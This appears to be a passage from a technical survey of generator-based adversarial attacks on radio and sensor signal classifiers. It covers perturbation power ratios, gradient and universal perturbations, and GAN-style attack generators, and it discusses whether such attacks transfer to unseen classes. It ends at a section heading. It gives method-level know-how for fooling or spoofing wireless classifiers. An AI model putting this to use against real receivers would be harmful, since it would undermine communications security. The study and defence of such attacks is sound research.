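# Generator-based adversarial attacks on signal classifiers and their transfer to unseen categories

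## Signal classifiers, adversarial signals and the meanings of "unseen category"

A signal classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a short stretch of a measured signal to one class from a fixed list. The signal may come from a radio receiver, a motion sensor on the wrist or electrodes on the chest. Like image classifiers, signal classifiers make errors when someone alters their input in a well-chosen way, and the alteration can be very small. An attacker can compute a new alteration for each signal or train a second neural network, called a generator, to produce deceptive signals in one forward pass. A forward pass is a single run through the network, with no further search.

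A generator would be much more useful to an attacker if it also worked on categories of signal absent from its training data. Whether it does depends partly on which kind of category the researcher held out: a class of signals to disguise, a class to imitate, or a method of attack. Success with one kind is weak evidence of success with the others.

### What the classifier receives and what it decides

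A radio receiver measures the incoming wave many times a second and stores two numbers each time. The in-phase component (I) is the part of the wave in step with a reference oscillation, and the quadrature component (Q) is the part a quarter of a cycle out of step. Together they determine the wave's amplitude and phase at that instant. The input to the classifier network is a window of N measurements, arranged as a table with two rows and N columns. The network computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score.

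Much of this work concerns modulation, the way a transmitter varies the amplitude, phase or frequency of a carrier wave to convey information. In *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016) treated recognizing modulation as a choice among N classes. They fed the raw I and Q values to a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along its input. Earlier systems used statistics that experts chose.

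Other classifiers use the same kind of input to identify the communication protocol, such as Wi-Fi or LTE, or the individual transmitter, since small flaws in a device's hardware leave a trace in whatever it sends. Sensor inputs have one row per channel instead of two rows. An accelerometer that measures movement along three axes has three channels, and an electrocardiogram has one or more. Classifiers use these inputs to decide whether a person is walking or sitting, or whether a heartbeat is normal.

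RadioML 2016.10a is the common test dataset for attacks on modulation classifiers. It contains 220,000 signals, 1,000 for each combination of 11 modulations and 20 noise levels. Each signal has 128 complex samples, or 256 real numbers. Eight of the modulations are digital. BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK shift the phase of the carrier, GFSK and CPFSK shift its frequency, PAM4 uses four amplitude levels, and QAM16 and QAM64 combine amplitude and phase. The three analog modulations are wideband FM (WBFM) and two forms of amplitude modulation (AM-DSB and AM-SSB).

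The signals are synthetic. O'Shea and West (2016), in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, used speech from a podcast for the analog modulations and the works of Shakespeare for the digital ones, scrambling the text so that zeros and ones were equally likely. They passed the result through a simulated channel with drifting clocks, fading, echoes and thermal noise, then cut it into windows and scaled each window to unit energy. DeepSig, the company that distributes the data, now offers its early datasets for "historical and educational usage" and recommends that researchers build new ones from real recordings. Even so, *HFEMCNet* (2026) and *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) still use RadioML 2016.10a as a benchmark.

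Some of its classes overlap. On an earlier release with a nearly identical list of modulations, O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy found two confusions that remained even in the cleanest signals. Their network misclassified 8PSK as QPSK, because the four phases of QPSK are among the eight of 8PSK and a window holds only 8 to 16 symbols. It also misclassified WBFM as AM-DSB, because a pause in the speech leaves only the carrier. This overlap makes it easier for an attacker to get 8PSK classified as QPSK.

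### Perturbations and spoofing signals

An attacker on the air cannot edit the numbers that enter somebody else's classifier. The attacker can only transmit, and whatever arrives adds to what is already there. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, write the received signal as

r = Hₜx + Hₐδ + n

where x is the legitimate signal, δ the attacker's addition and n the noise, while Hₜ and Hₐ describe what the two radio paths do to x and δ on the way. The addition δ is an adversarial perturbation. In a non-targeted attack any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack the attacker wants a particular one, for instance that the receiver label a QPSK signal as QAM16.

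Unlike a perturbation, a spoofing signal is sent when no legitimate transmission is present. The attacker transmits a whole synthetic signal meant to pass as one from a legitimate transmitter. The term Hₜx therefore drops out of the equation, leaving no signal under attack against which to measure the size of the attack, so results for spoofing and perturbation do not share a scale.

A sender can also perturb its own signal so that an eavesdropper cannot recognise the modulation, as in *Dual-Domain Constraints* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025). The mathematics is almost the same as for an intruder's attack, but the sender knows exactly which signal it is disguising.

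### How strong is a perturbation?

Three ratios of power describe the situation at the receiver. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the legitimate signal with the noise. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, added the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) and the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR). With P for power,

PSR = P(perturbation) / P(signal) = [P(perturbation) / P(noise)] × [P(noise) / P(signal)] = PNR / SNR.

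Engineers state such ratios in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

PSR [dB] = PNR [dB] − SNR [dB].

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB, the signal and the noise have equal power, and every 10 dB changes the ratio by a factor of ten. The SNRs in RadioML 2016.10a range from −20 dB, where the noise has a hundred times the power of the signal, to 18 dB, where the signal has about 63 times the power of the noise.

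Sadeghi and Larsson proposed calling a perturbation "(quasi) imperceptible" when its power does not exceed that of the noise, which means a PNR of at most 0 dB. Later papers adopted this convention, including *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024). A perturbation that meets this definition can still be stronger than the signal. At a PNR of 0 dB and an SNR of 10 dB, the PSR is 0 − 10 = −10 dB, so the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power. At the same PNR and an SNR of −10 dB, the PSR is 0 + 10 = 10 dB, so the perturbation has ten times the signal's power.

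Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, define concealment relative to signal power rather than noise power. A published detector can find interference 10 dB weaker than the legitimate signal, so they conclude that a hidden perturbation must be weaker still. This means PSR must stay below −10 dB, or equivalently PNR below SNR − 10 dB. Their criterion matches Sadeghi and Larsson's at an SNR of 10 dB. At −10 dB, Zhang and colleagues would require a PNR below −20 dB, a hundred times less power than Sadeghi and Larsson allow. At 18 dB, they would accept a perturbation up to 8 dB stronger than the noise. Either criterion is valid, but a claim of stealth means little unless the reader knows which one was used and at what SNR.

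The word "signal" can also mislead, because the stored windows of RadioML already contain noise. The measured power of a stored window therefore includes both signal and noise, which makes a large difference at low SNR. In the −10 dB case above, the perturbation has ten times the power of the clean signal but only about 0.9 times the power of the noisy window, so a paper could report the same attack with a PSR of 10 dB or −0.4 dB. At an SNR of 10 dB, the two PSR values differ by less than half a decibel.

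A perturbation's power also doesn't show where in the spectrum its energy lies. Wen and colleagues set several attacks to the same PSR of −20 dB on signals with an SNR of 18 dB. A standard one-step gradient attack fooled the classifier on 91.88% of signals. When the receiver filtered the signals to keep only the useful band, that rate fell to 41.08%, because much of the perturbation lay outside the band. The filter only reduced the success rate from 92.84% to 90.17% for a version of the attack confined to the useful band and to the moments that most affected the classifier's output.

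### Gradient attacks and universal perturbations

The methods against which researchers measure a generator mostly start from the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss is the number that training drives down, and it is large when the classifier is wrong. Its gradient with respect to the input gives, for each of the 256 numbers in a RadioML window, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

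η = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation, L the loss, θ the classifier's weights, x the signal and y its true class. Every number in the signal moves up or down by the same amount ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each and bringing the result back within ε of the original if it has moved further. Zhang and colleagues found PGD generally stronger than the single-step method, with most of the gain in the first few steps. Both are still in regular use. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes them among the attacks a defence must withstand.

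ε cannot be compared across datasets. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a perturbation 10 dB below the signal corresponded to an ε of about 0.25 on their protocol data and about 0.002 on RadioML, because the stored amplitudes differ. This is one good reason to report power ratios.

Sadeghi and Larsson worked in terms of perturbation power from the start. For each signal, they followed the gradient towards every possible wrong class, used bisection to find the smallest step that changed the classifier's prediction, and kept the class that needed the smallest step. Against VT-CNN2, the small convolutional network usually paired with RadioML, a perturbation about as strong as the noise could raise misclassification to 100% at all three noise levels they plotted. This is close to a best case for the attacker, who knows the network, the exact signal and its timing.

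A universal, or input-agnostic, perturbation is one fixed waveform that the attacker can add to any signal without knowing what that signal is. To build one, Sadeghi and Larsson computed the gradient direction for each signal in a random sample, stacked these directions into a matrix and took its first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. Scaled to a PSR of −10 dB, this waveform cut the accuracy of VT-CNN2 by half, far more than Gaussian noise of equal power did. With 50 sample signals, the computation took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for an older method from image recognition.

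Sadeghi and Larsson found that timing mattered little, since random circular shifts of the waveform did nearly as much damage as the unshifted version. Zhang and colleagues argue that timing does matter when the shift is a fraction of a window. The circular shifts seem to cover that case, provided the attacker repeats the waveform without a gap.

A universal perturbation is the natural baseline for an input-agnostic generator, because neither uses the input signal. The universal perturbation is a fixed waveform that takes no further computation to produce once it has been found. A generator therefore needs some advantage over it, such as a stronger effect or varied waveforms that a receiver cannot simply learn and subtract.

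### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target classifier and its weights, and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights or gradients, though papers differ on what else the attacker lacks. Some black-box methods submit signals and read the classifier's score for every class, while a decision-only attacker sees just the final label. In an over-the-air attack, the attacker may not see even the label, unless they can infer it from what the receiver does next.

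Attackers usually get around this problem by training a surrogate classifier and attacking it in place of the real one. Sadeghi and Larsson built a universal perturbation on a plain fully connected network and used it on VT-CNN2, where it was about as effective as one built on VT-CNN2 directly. Zhang and colleagues compared attackers who knew the target's full design but not its weights, only its rough layout, only its general type, or nothing about it. On RadioML, attackers who knew the design or the layout did almost as much damage as a white-box attacker. The other two did less, but still more than random noise of the same power.

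Attacks differ not only in what the attacker knows about the classifier, but also in whether the attacker knows the signal about to arrive, its timing, and the channel between attacker and receiver. An attack described as black-box may still assume that the attacker knows all three.

Similarly, published success rates need some care because they can include signals that the classifier would have got wrong without an attack. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) defines the success of a non-targeted attack as the share of all test signals whose predicted class differs from the true one. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy found accuracies of around 50% at an SNR of −6 dB, so an attacker who transmitted nothing would score about 50% by this definition. The evasion rate avoids this problem by counting only signals that the classifier had right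 before the attack.

### Three meanings of "unseen category"

Suppose a researcher trains a generator on ten of the eleven RadioML modulations, leaving out GFSK, to attack a classifier that covers all eleven. If the researcher then uses the generator to disguise GFSK signals, GFSK is an unseen source class. The attack could still work if GFSK has enough in common with the other classes. A universal perturbation is a single waveform that makes a classifier mislabel many different signals, and the generator may have learned similar perturbations that also work on GFSK.

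The researcher could instead use the generator to make other signals look like GFSK, or to produce a GFSK signal from scratch. GFSK is then an unseen target class, and the task is much harder. A class-conditioned generator takes the desired class as an input, often encoded as a row of zeros with a single one. If the position for GFSK held a zero throughout training, the weights attached to it kept their random initial values, so setting it to one afterwards gives the generator no information about what GFSK looks like. The generator would need that information from elsewhere, perhaps from a sample of the new class or a description that relates it to known ones. The equivalent in spoofing is to imitate a transmitter that the attacker has no recordings of.

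An unseen attack type is one that the defence was not trained on. For example, a researcher might train a defence on FGSM examples and then test it against PGD or a generator's output. If the generator's output defeats the defence, that doesn't show whether the generator works on new classes, because it may have been trained on every class in the dataset.

These terms are easy to confuse in intrusion detection, where the classifier labels network traffic as harmless or as a kind of attack, such as a flood of requests or a scan for open ports. A generator in this field disguises malicious traffic as harmless. A researcher who trains the generator without port scans and then uses it to disguise them may well write of an "unseen attack". By the definitions above, port scans are then an unseen source class, because they are what the generator has to disguise. An "unseen attack type" is a method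 of deception that was missing from the defence's training.

Many experiments show generalisation of a more modest kind:

- New samples of known classes. Sadeghi and Larsson used half of RadioML for training and half for testing, with all eleven modulations in both halves.
- New models, as when a perturbation built on a surrogate fools a different network.
- New channels or recording conditions. Snoap, Popescu and Spooner (2023) trained classifiers on one set of digitally modulated signals and tested them on another that contained similar classes but had been generated independently by other means.
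- New people. A person whose gait the generator never met is still walking, and "walking" is a known class.

Any of these can be hard, and a new channel may matter more to a real attacker than a new class, but none of them involves leaving a category out of training.

It also matters whether the unseen category is missing from the training data of the target classifier or of the attack generator. Zhang and colleagues mention networks built to recognise that a signal belongs to none of their training classes. An ordinary classifier can only assign the labels it was trained on, so it mislabels every signal from an unknown class even without an attack, and these errors should not count as successes for the attacker. A fair test of an unseen source class therefore needs a target classifier that was trained on that class and labels its signals correctly before the attack.

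Even then, the held-out class can influence the generator through the surrogate. If the surrogate learned all eleven modulations, its gradients carry information about GFSK into the training of a generator that never received a GFSK signal. How much a hold-out removes also depends on the class. Holding out 8PSK while QPSK stays in training removes relatively little, because the two share so much, whereas holding out every analog modulation would leave the generator with no speech signals.

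## How a generator is trained against a classifier

Most generators that attack signal classifiers adapt the generative adversarial network (GAN), a method for producing artificial images. The original GAN learns only to produce new samples that resemble its training data. To turn it into an attack, researchers add the classifier they want to mislead, or a surrogate for it, to the loss.

### The original GAN objective

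In 2014, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks against each other. The generator G turns a vector z of random numbers into a sample. The discriminator D receives either a real sample x or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. Both networks work on a single quantity V, which training raises by adjusting D and lowers by adjusting G:

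min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E_x is an average over real samples, and E_z is an average over random vectors. The first term is high when D gives real samples a high probability, and the second is high when D gives generated samples a low probability.

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator D outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the densities of real and generated samples at x. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with this discriminator, V reaches its minimum of −log 4 only when the two densities are equal. The discriminator then outputs one half everywhere, which is no better than guessing.

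The proof applies to densities that can take any shape, but a real network can only adjust a finite set of weights, as Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that with neural networks the problem is nonconvex for the generator and nonconcave for the discriminator, so the classical conditions for global convergence do not hold.

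Training alternates between one or more updates of D and one update of G. Early on, D often rejects G's crude output with near certainty, and log(1 − D(G(z))) becomes so flat that G gets almost no gradient. The usual remedy is to train G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. Another common problem is collapse, in which G turns many different random vectors into nearly the same output. This is a serious fault in an attack generator, because one that always produces the same waveform has no advantage over a stored universal perturbation.

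In a GAN, "adversarial" refers to the contest between G and D, whereas in "adversarial perturbation" it refers to misleading a classifier. The attacks below combine the two ideas.

### Adding the classifier to the loss

A general loss for an attack generator has three terms:

L = L_fool + α · L_natural + β · L_power

L_fool is low when the classifier makes the error the attacker wants. L_natural is low when the output resembles natural signals or noise, and L_power is low when the perturbation is weak. The constants α and β set the balance among the three terms.

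Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, used all three terms in an attack on image classifiers that they named AdvGAN. For a targeted attack towards class t, the terms are

L_fool = E_x[ℓ_f(x + G(x), t)]

L_natural = E_x[log D(x)] + E_x[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))]

L_power = E_x[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)]

The function ℓ_f is the ordinary training loss of the classifier f, with t in place of the correct label. L_natural is the GAN objective again, with perturbed images in place of wholly synthetic ones. L_power is zero until the size of the perturbation, ‖G(x)‖₂, exceeds a limit c, and then grows in proportion to the excess.

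Non-targeted attacks need a different L_fool. Let q be the probability that the classifier gives to its original answer after the perturbation is added. The obvious choice is to maximise the classifier's usual loss, −log q. *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha et al., 2017) instead minimises −log(1 − q). Both push q down, but they weight the signals differently. The gradient of −log q with respect to the original answer's score has size 1 − q, while that of −log(1 − q) has size q. For a signal still classified correctly with q = 0.99, these sizes are 0.01 and 0.99. Maximising the usual loss therefore gives most weight to signals that are already misclassified, while the NAG loss gives most weight to those that aren't.

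Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, use a loss term based on the gap between the log-probabilities of the classifier's original prediction and the most likely other class. In their experiments, this term stops falling once the other class becomes more likely, so that image no longer influences training through it.

The power limit can be a penalty or a hard bound. Hayes and Danezis penalise the size of the perturbation, and AdvGAN does so only above a threshold. NAG's last layer limits every value to a fixed range. In *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2021) multiply the raw output G′(z) by min(1, ε/‖G′(z)‖), where ε is the limit, so only outputs that exceed the limit shrink. This method suits radio best because a researcher who reports results at a stated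 PNR or PSR needs every perturbation to stay within it, and a penalty can't guarantee that.

L_natural also needs adapting for radio. A perturbed image should look like an image, but a receiver expects noise on top of any signal. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021) therefore train their discriminator to distinguish the perturbation alone from Gaussian noise.

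Researchers disagree about whether a discriminator helps to fool the classifier. On images of handwritten digits, Xiao and colleagues measured a success rate of 98.3% with all three terms and 91.1% without the discriminator, at the same limit on the perturbation. But Hashemi and colleagues report that in other work, mixing the two aims gave poorer attacks and led researchers to train the generator alone. An extra requirement cannot improve the best attack within the limit, so if the discriminator helped Xiao and colleagues, it must have made a good attack easier to find. That effect could well vary with the data and the network. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cautions that AdvGAN's advantage over older attacks may not hold in broader comparisons.

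### One step of training

Consider a generator that receives only noise and attacks a modulation classifier. One training step goes as follows.

1. The attacker draws a batch of recorded signals x₁, …, x_B from the training set, and the same number of random vectors z₁, …, z_B.
2. The generator turns each vector into a perturbation δᵢ = G(zᵢ), and the program scales down any that exceed the power limit.
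3. The program adds each perturbation to one signal, giving xᵢ + δᵢ. A simulation of radio can first alter δᵢ as the path to the receiver would.
4. The classifier processes both the clean and the perturbed signals. Its weights stay fixed throughout.
5. The program computes the three terms of the loss and averages them over the batch.
6. The program updates the generator's weights θ_G to reduce the loss. If there is a discriminator, it gets an update of its own on a mixture of natural and generated samples.

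The last step uses the chain rule:

∂L_fool/∂θ_G = (∂L_fool/∂δ) · (∂δ/∂θ_G)

The first factor is the gradient that FGSM uses once, for a single signal. Training a generator computes this gradient for thousands of signals and accumulates the results in θ_G.

In a plain GAN, the discriminator keeps improving, so the generator G's objective keeps changing. When G is trained against a frozen classifier with no discriminator, only G changes, and training is ordinary minimisation. Mopuri and colleagues, who replaced the discriminator with the target classifier, count this as an advantage of their method.

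### Four kinds of input

Generators with almost the same loss can differ greatly in what they demand of the attacker, depending on what they take as input.

| Input | Output | What the attacker must know when the attack takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise z | G(z) | Nothing about the signal |
| The signal x | G(x) | The signal itself, before it reaches the classifier |
| A class label c, often with noise | G(z, c) | Which class to disguise or imitate |
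| Channel information h, often with noise | G(z, h) | Something about the radio path to the receiver |

Generators that receive only noise first appeared in two image papers released within days of each other in 2017. Hayes and Danezis called theirs a universal adversarial network, and Mopuri and colleagues called theirs NAG, for "network for adversary generation". Because neither generator receives the image, each output is a universal perturbation, and a new noise vector z gives a new one.

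Both papers compared their generators with the original method for universal perturbations, published the year before in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016). That method goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's predicted class, the method adds the smallest further step that does, then shrinks the result back within the size limit.

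Mopuri and colleagues beat it in 33 of 36 pairings of the network used for training and the network under attack. Hayes and Danezis's results depend on how they measured the perturbation. When they limited the largest change to any one pixel, their generator caused more errors on new images against all six classifiers. When they limited the Euclidean norm, it did so against only two of the six, and most of the differences were small. A radio power limit restricts the perturbation's energy, which is the square of its Euclidean norm. These image results therefore give little reason to expect a generator to outdo a single good universal perturbation at equal power.

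The main benefit is variety, which seems to weaken the attack very little. Hayes and Danezis also trained a generator on one fixed random vector, so it could produce only a single perturbation, and the error rates it caused were within about a percentage point of the original's. Mopuri and colleagues encouraged variety with an extra loss term. At each step, they also add the same perturbations to the images in a different order, and the term is low when two perturbations of the same image lead to very different classifier outputs.

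AdvGAN takes the image as input, so it can tailor the perturbation to that image. A slightly earlier network by Baluja and Fischer is similar but has no discriminator. This design is awkward for a radio intruder because the legitimate signal is already on its way when the intruder first receives it. It suits a sender who disguises its own transmission, or an attacker with access to the data between the antenna and the classifier.

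When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs, they suggested giving the class label to both networks. *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (2018) starts with a generator already trained to produce images of a requested class, and retrains it until its images mislead a classifier. Because it generates a whole image, its counterpart in radio is a spoofing signal. The quality of the images depends heavily on the quality of the original GAN. In other designs, the label could instead specify the class of the signal to disguise.

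Channel information matters because the channel changes the perturbation on its way to the receiver. Kim and colleagues showed that a perturbation designed for the channel to one receiver can fool the classifier there but fail against one at another receiver. A generator could take a channel estimate as input. The attacker can also train it on many simulated channels so that its output works for most of them. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs* (2023), for instance, the attacker knows only the distribution of the channel.

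### Speed at attack time and the cost of training

A trained generator produces adversarial examples quickly because the optimisation was done during training. Xiao and colleagues found that AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial images in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an attack that solves an optimisation problem for each image. FGSM has to run the classifier forwards and backwards for each input, while AdvGAN only runs its generator forwards.

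Generation speed matters mainly for a signal-fed generator, which has to keep up with the transmission. A noise-fed generator can produce perturbations before any signal arrives, so its speed is rarely the bottleneck. At a million complex samples per second, a 128-sample window lasts 128 microseconds. AdvGAN's average of under 10 microseconds per image is well below that, but it is an average over 1,000 images, not the delay for a single one. An attacker using a signal-fed generator also has to receive the signal before generating the perturbation.

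Training a generator requires data and access to a classifier. When Mopuri and colleagues attacked one large image classifier, the share of images whose predicted class changed rose from 61.54% with 1,000 training images to 87.24% with 10,000 and 91.16% with 50,000. Hayes and Danezis found a similar pattern on a ten-class dataset. Training on fifty images, five from each class, produced an attack that fooled the classifier on 17.1% of new images. Using a fifth of the training set raised this to 80.2%, and further data added only a few percentage points. Both experiments kept every class in the training data, so they show the effect of having fewer examples but not fewer classes.

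Training the generator requires gradients from a classifier. Xiao and colleagues call the attack "semi-whitebox" because the attacker no longer needs the target once training ends. If the attacker can see only the target's outputs, they train a surrogate on those outputs. On a dataset of small photographs, a targeted attack using a surrogate trained once, on ordinary images, succeeded on only 10.3% and 13.3% of images for two target networks. When they kept training the surrogate on the target's outputs for newly generated adversarial images, success rose to 78.5% and 81.8%.

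The lower figures are closer to what an attacker on the air would achieve, since such an attacker rarely gets such answers, but they may still be too low for radio. Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation was almost as effective against VT-CNN2 as against the surrogate, although their attack was non-targeted, which is easier.

Several later changes to the loss aim to make generators work against unfamiliar classifiers. Hashemi and colleagues found that image networks are most alike in their first layer, so they added a term that disturbs that layer. Mopuri and colleagues trained one generator against four classifiers. It changed the predictions of three other classifiers on 76.40% of images, compared with 60% to 71% for generators trained against only one of the four. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024) still describes AdvGAN as having difficulty producing images that both transfer and closely resemble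 the originals. All of these studies test generators on new classifiers but keep the same classes.

### What the loss implies for an absent class

For a noise-fed generator, write the misclassification term as a sum over classes, where π_k is the share of training signals that belong to class k:

L_fool = Σ_k π_k · E[ loss on x + G(z), for x in class k ]

Holding out class C sets π_C to zero, so the training loss no longer includes the perturbation's effect on signals of C. Two generators with the same training loss can then have opposite effects on C, with one disguising every signal and the other making them easier to recognise. Training therefore neither guarantees nor rules out a successful attack on C.

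A noise-fed generator can be used on C without any change, because it doesn't take the signal as input. A signal-fed generator will accept a signal of C, but it has to extrapolate from the signals it was trained on. A label-fed generator has no trained input for C. An attacker who wants to disguise signals of C could enter the label of a similar class and hope that the resulting perturbation works on C too. Channel information doesn't help, because it contains no information about class.

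Better training makes a generator of whole signals less likely to produce categories missing from its training data. At the optimum of the original GAN objective, the generator reproduces the distribution of its training data exactly. If that data contains ten modulations, a generator at this optimum produces only those ten.

Any success in disguising an unseen class must therefore come from something the classes share inside the classifier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found signs of this in image networks. For each of many images, they computed the smallest perturbation that changed the predicted class. This perturbation points straight across the nearest decision boundary. Most of these directions lay within a small number of shared dimensions. A random perturbation drawn from the 100 most important dimensions fooled the network on nearly 38% of images that had not been used to find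 those dimensions, compared with about 10% for a random perturbation of the same size drawn from the whole space.

One experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues seems to bear directly on unseen classes. They built a universal perturbation from only 500 images, on a task with 1,000 classes, so at least half the classes had no image in the set. The perturbation fooled more than 30% of the validation images. This suggests that it works on unseen classes, but it isn't a held-out test, because they did not report the results by class. The classes with an image in the set could account for up to half of the validation images, and a perturbation that fooled 60% of those and no others would also score 30%. Such a sharp divide seems very unlikely, but the published figure does not rule it out.

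*Dominant Patterns* (2021) suggests that using images from only a few classes weakens an attack. It builds universal perturbations without a generator network, using substitute images instead of the classifier's training data. Artificial images of only four classes gave weaker attacks than varied photographs, and the paper attributes the difference mainly to the artificial images' lack of diversity. The two sets also differed in other ways, since one was synthetic and the other real.

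### A linear illustration

A small invented example shows how one perturbation can succeed, fail or backfire on different classes. Suppose that a classifier has three classes and computes its scores linearly:

s_k(x + δ) = w_k · (x + δ) + b_k = s_k(x) + w_k · δ

The perturbation δ shifts the score of class k by w_k · δ for any signal x. Let these shifts be −1 for A, +1 for B and 0 for C. The perturbation raises B's score by 2 relative to A and by 1 relative to C. Suppose an attacker wanted signals classified as B, and found this perturbation using signals from A while holding out C.

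| True class and margin | Scores of A, B, C before | Scores of A, B, C after | Answer after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ahead by 1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 1, 0 | B |
| C, ahead by 0.8 | 0, 0, 0.8 | −1, 1, 0.8 | B |
| C, ahead by 1.3 | 0, 0, 1.3 | −1, 1, 1.3 | C |
| B, ahead by 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0 | −1, 1.5, 0 | B |

The signal of A flips because its margin over B was less than 2. Signals of C flip only if their margin over B was less than 1, so the attack flips only the first of the two. Raising the perturbation's power by about 2.3 dB would bring the second signal of C to the point of flipping. Signals of B don't flip, because the attack increases their margin over both A and C.

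The attack worked on signals of C because w_C happened to give a shift of 0. If the shift had been +1.5, signals of C would also have become harder to misclassify. The classifier would still have misclassified the signal of A, but as C.

Whether a perturbation flips a classifier's decision depends as much on the input's margin as on the shift the perturbation causes. In Hayes and Danezis's targeted attacks on image networks, training first found perturbations that flipped images the classifier had barely got right, and took much longer to flip images it had classified confidently. In radio, noise makes many margins small, so signals from a held-out class at low SNR may flip under almost any disturbance. A fair test therefore also measures the effect of random noise of the same power as the perturbation.

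A real classifier is nonlinear, so the shift in each score depends on the signal. For a small perturbation δ, the shift is approximately ∇s_k(x) · δ, and the gradient changes with x. The same waveform can flip one signal of C and make another harder to flip, and it may also flip some signals of B. More power doesn't always help, because a stronger perturbation can move a signal through one wrong region and back into the right one. The shared directions that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found suggest that these gradients often agree across classes, but the training loss only measures this for the classes in the training set.

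Unlike in image attacks, a radio attacker who is not synchronised with the legitimate transmitter cannot control the phase at which the perturbation arrives, and a shift of half a cycle turns δ into −δ. In the linear example, that would reverse every shift, making signals of A less likely to be misclassified and signals of B more likely. To account for this, Bahramali and colleagues rotate each perturbation by a random phase during training.

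Real networks show a drift like the one towards B in the example. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal perturbation sends most images into a few "dominant labels", although their method does not require this. *FG-UAP* (2022) reports the same tendency for its own perturbations, and finds that the most common wrong answer is the class the network predicts when given the perturbation alone. This also holds in the linear example. If the constants b_k are equal, δ alone scores −1, 1 and 0, so the classifier predicts B.

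This tendency limits what an input-agnostic attack can achieve. If a perturbation sent every signal of an eleven-class dataset into one class, signals of that class would still get the right label. If the classes were equal in size and the classifier had labeled every signal correctly before the attack, the evasion rate could not exceed 10/11, or about 91%. A generator with varied output can spread the errors across more classes. For one image classifier with 1,000 classes, 257 classes accounted for 95% of the predictions after the attack by Mopuri and colleagues, compared with 173 for the older universal perturbation. On another classifier, raising the weight of the diversity term a hundredfold increased that count from 253 to 348 but reduced the share of changed predictions from 89.04% to 76.26%.

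Dominant labels can also distort a test on a held-out class. Suppose the attacker in the example trains on signals of A and B, accepts any wrong label, and uses a surrogate trained on all three classes. A perturbation that pushes every signal into B leaves the signals of B correctly classified, whereas one that pushes every signal into C fools the surrogate on the whole training set, which contains no signals of C. If C is as easy to reach as B, the perturbation toward C has the lower loss, and training will tend to find it. Holding out C then makes its signals harder to disguise. A surrogate trained without C avoids this effect because it has no C label to push signals into.

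## Simulated perturbation attacks with simple channels

Two groups built generators that turn random noise into attacks on radio receivers, and tested them only in simulation. Both attacked the VT-CNN2 classifier on signals from RadioML 2016.10a, and neither modelled fading between the attacker and the receiver. Bahramali and colleagues (2021) simulated an attacker who transmits the perturbation and cannot control its phase on arrival. Freitas de Araujo-Filho, Kaddoum and colleagues (2022) assumed in *Multi-Objective GAN-Based Adversarial Attack Technique for Modulation Classifiers* that malware adds the perturbation inside the receiver, so it is never transmitted by radio.

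### One design for three wireless tasks

Bahramali and colleagues trained a separate generator against each of three networks. The first was VT-CNN2, and the second was the receiver in an autoencoder communication system, where one network encodes each of 16 messages as seven complex numbers and another recovers the message from the received signal. The third was an OFDM receiver that takes a block of known pilot symbols and a block of data, and outputs the transmitted bits. OFDM, which is used in Wi-Fi and 4G, spreads data over many narrow subcarriers.

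The input-agnostic objective for the generator G is the same for all three:

max_G E_z [ Σ_y ℓ( f(y + G(z)), f(y) ) ]

Here y is a received signal with its noise included, z is a vector of random numbers between 0 and 1, and ℓ is the loss of the network f. Training compares the network's output on the perturbed signal with its output on the clean one, so the attacker needs no true labels.

The program scales down any perturbation that exceeds the power limit, as in Hashemi and colleagues' method. The loss has two further terms. One uses a discriminator to push the perturbations towards Gaussian noise. The other keeps them varied by rewarding a large Euclidean distance between successive perturbations.

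To model the unknown phase, the program rotates each perturbation by a random angle θ before adding it to the signal:

δ′_I = δ_I cos θ − δ_Q sin θ

δ′_Q = δ_Q cos θ + δ_I sin θ

One angle applies to the whole window.

### Disguising the perturbation as noise

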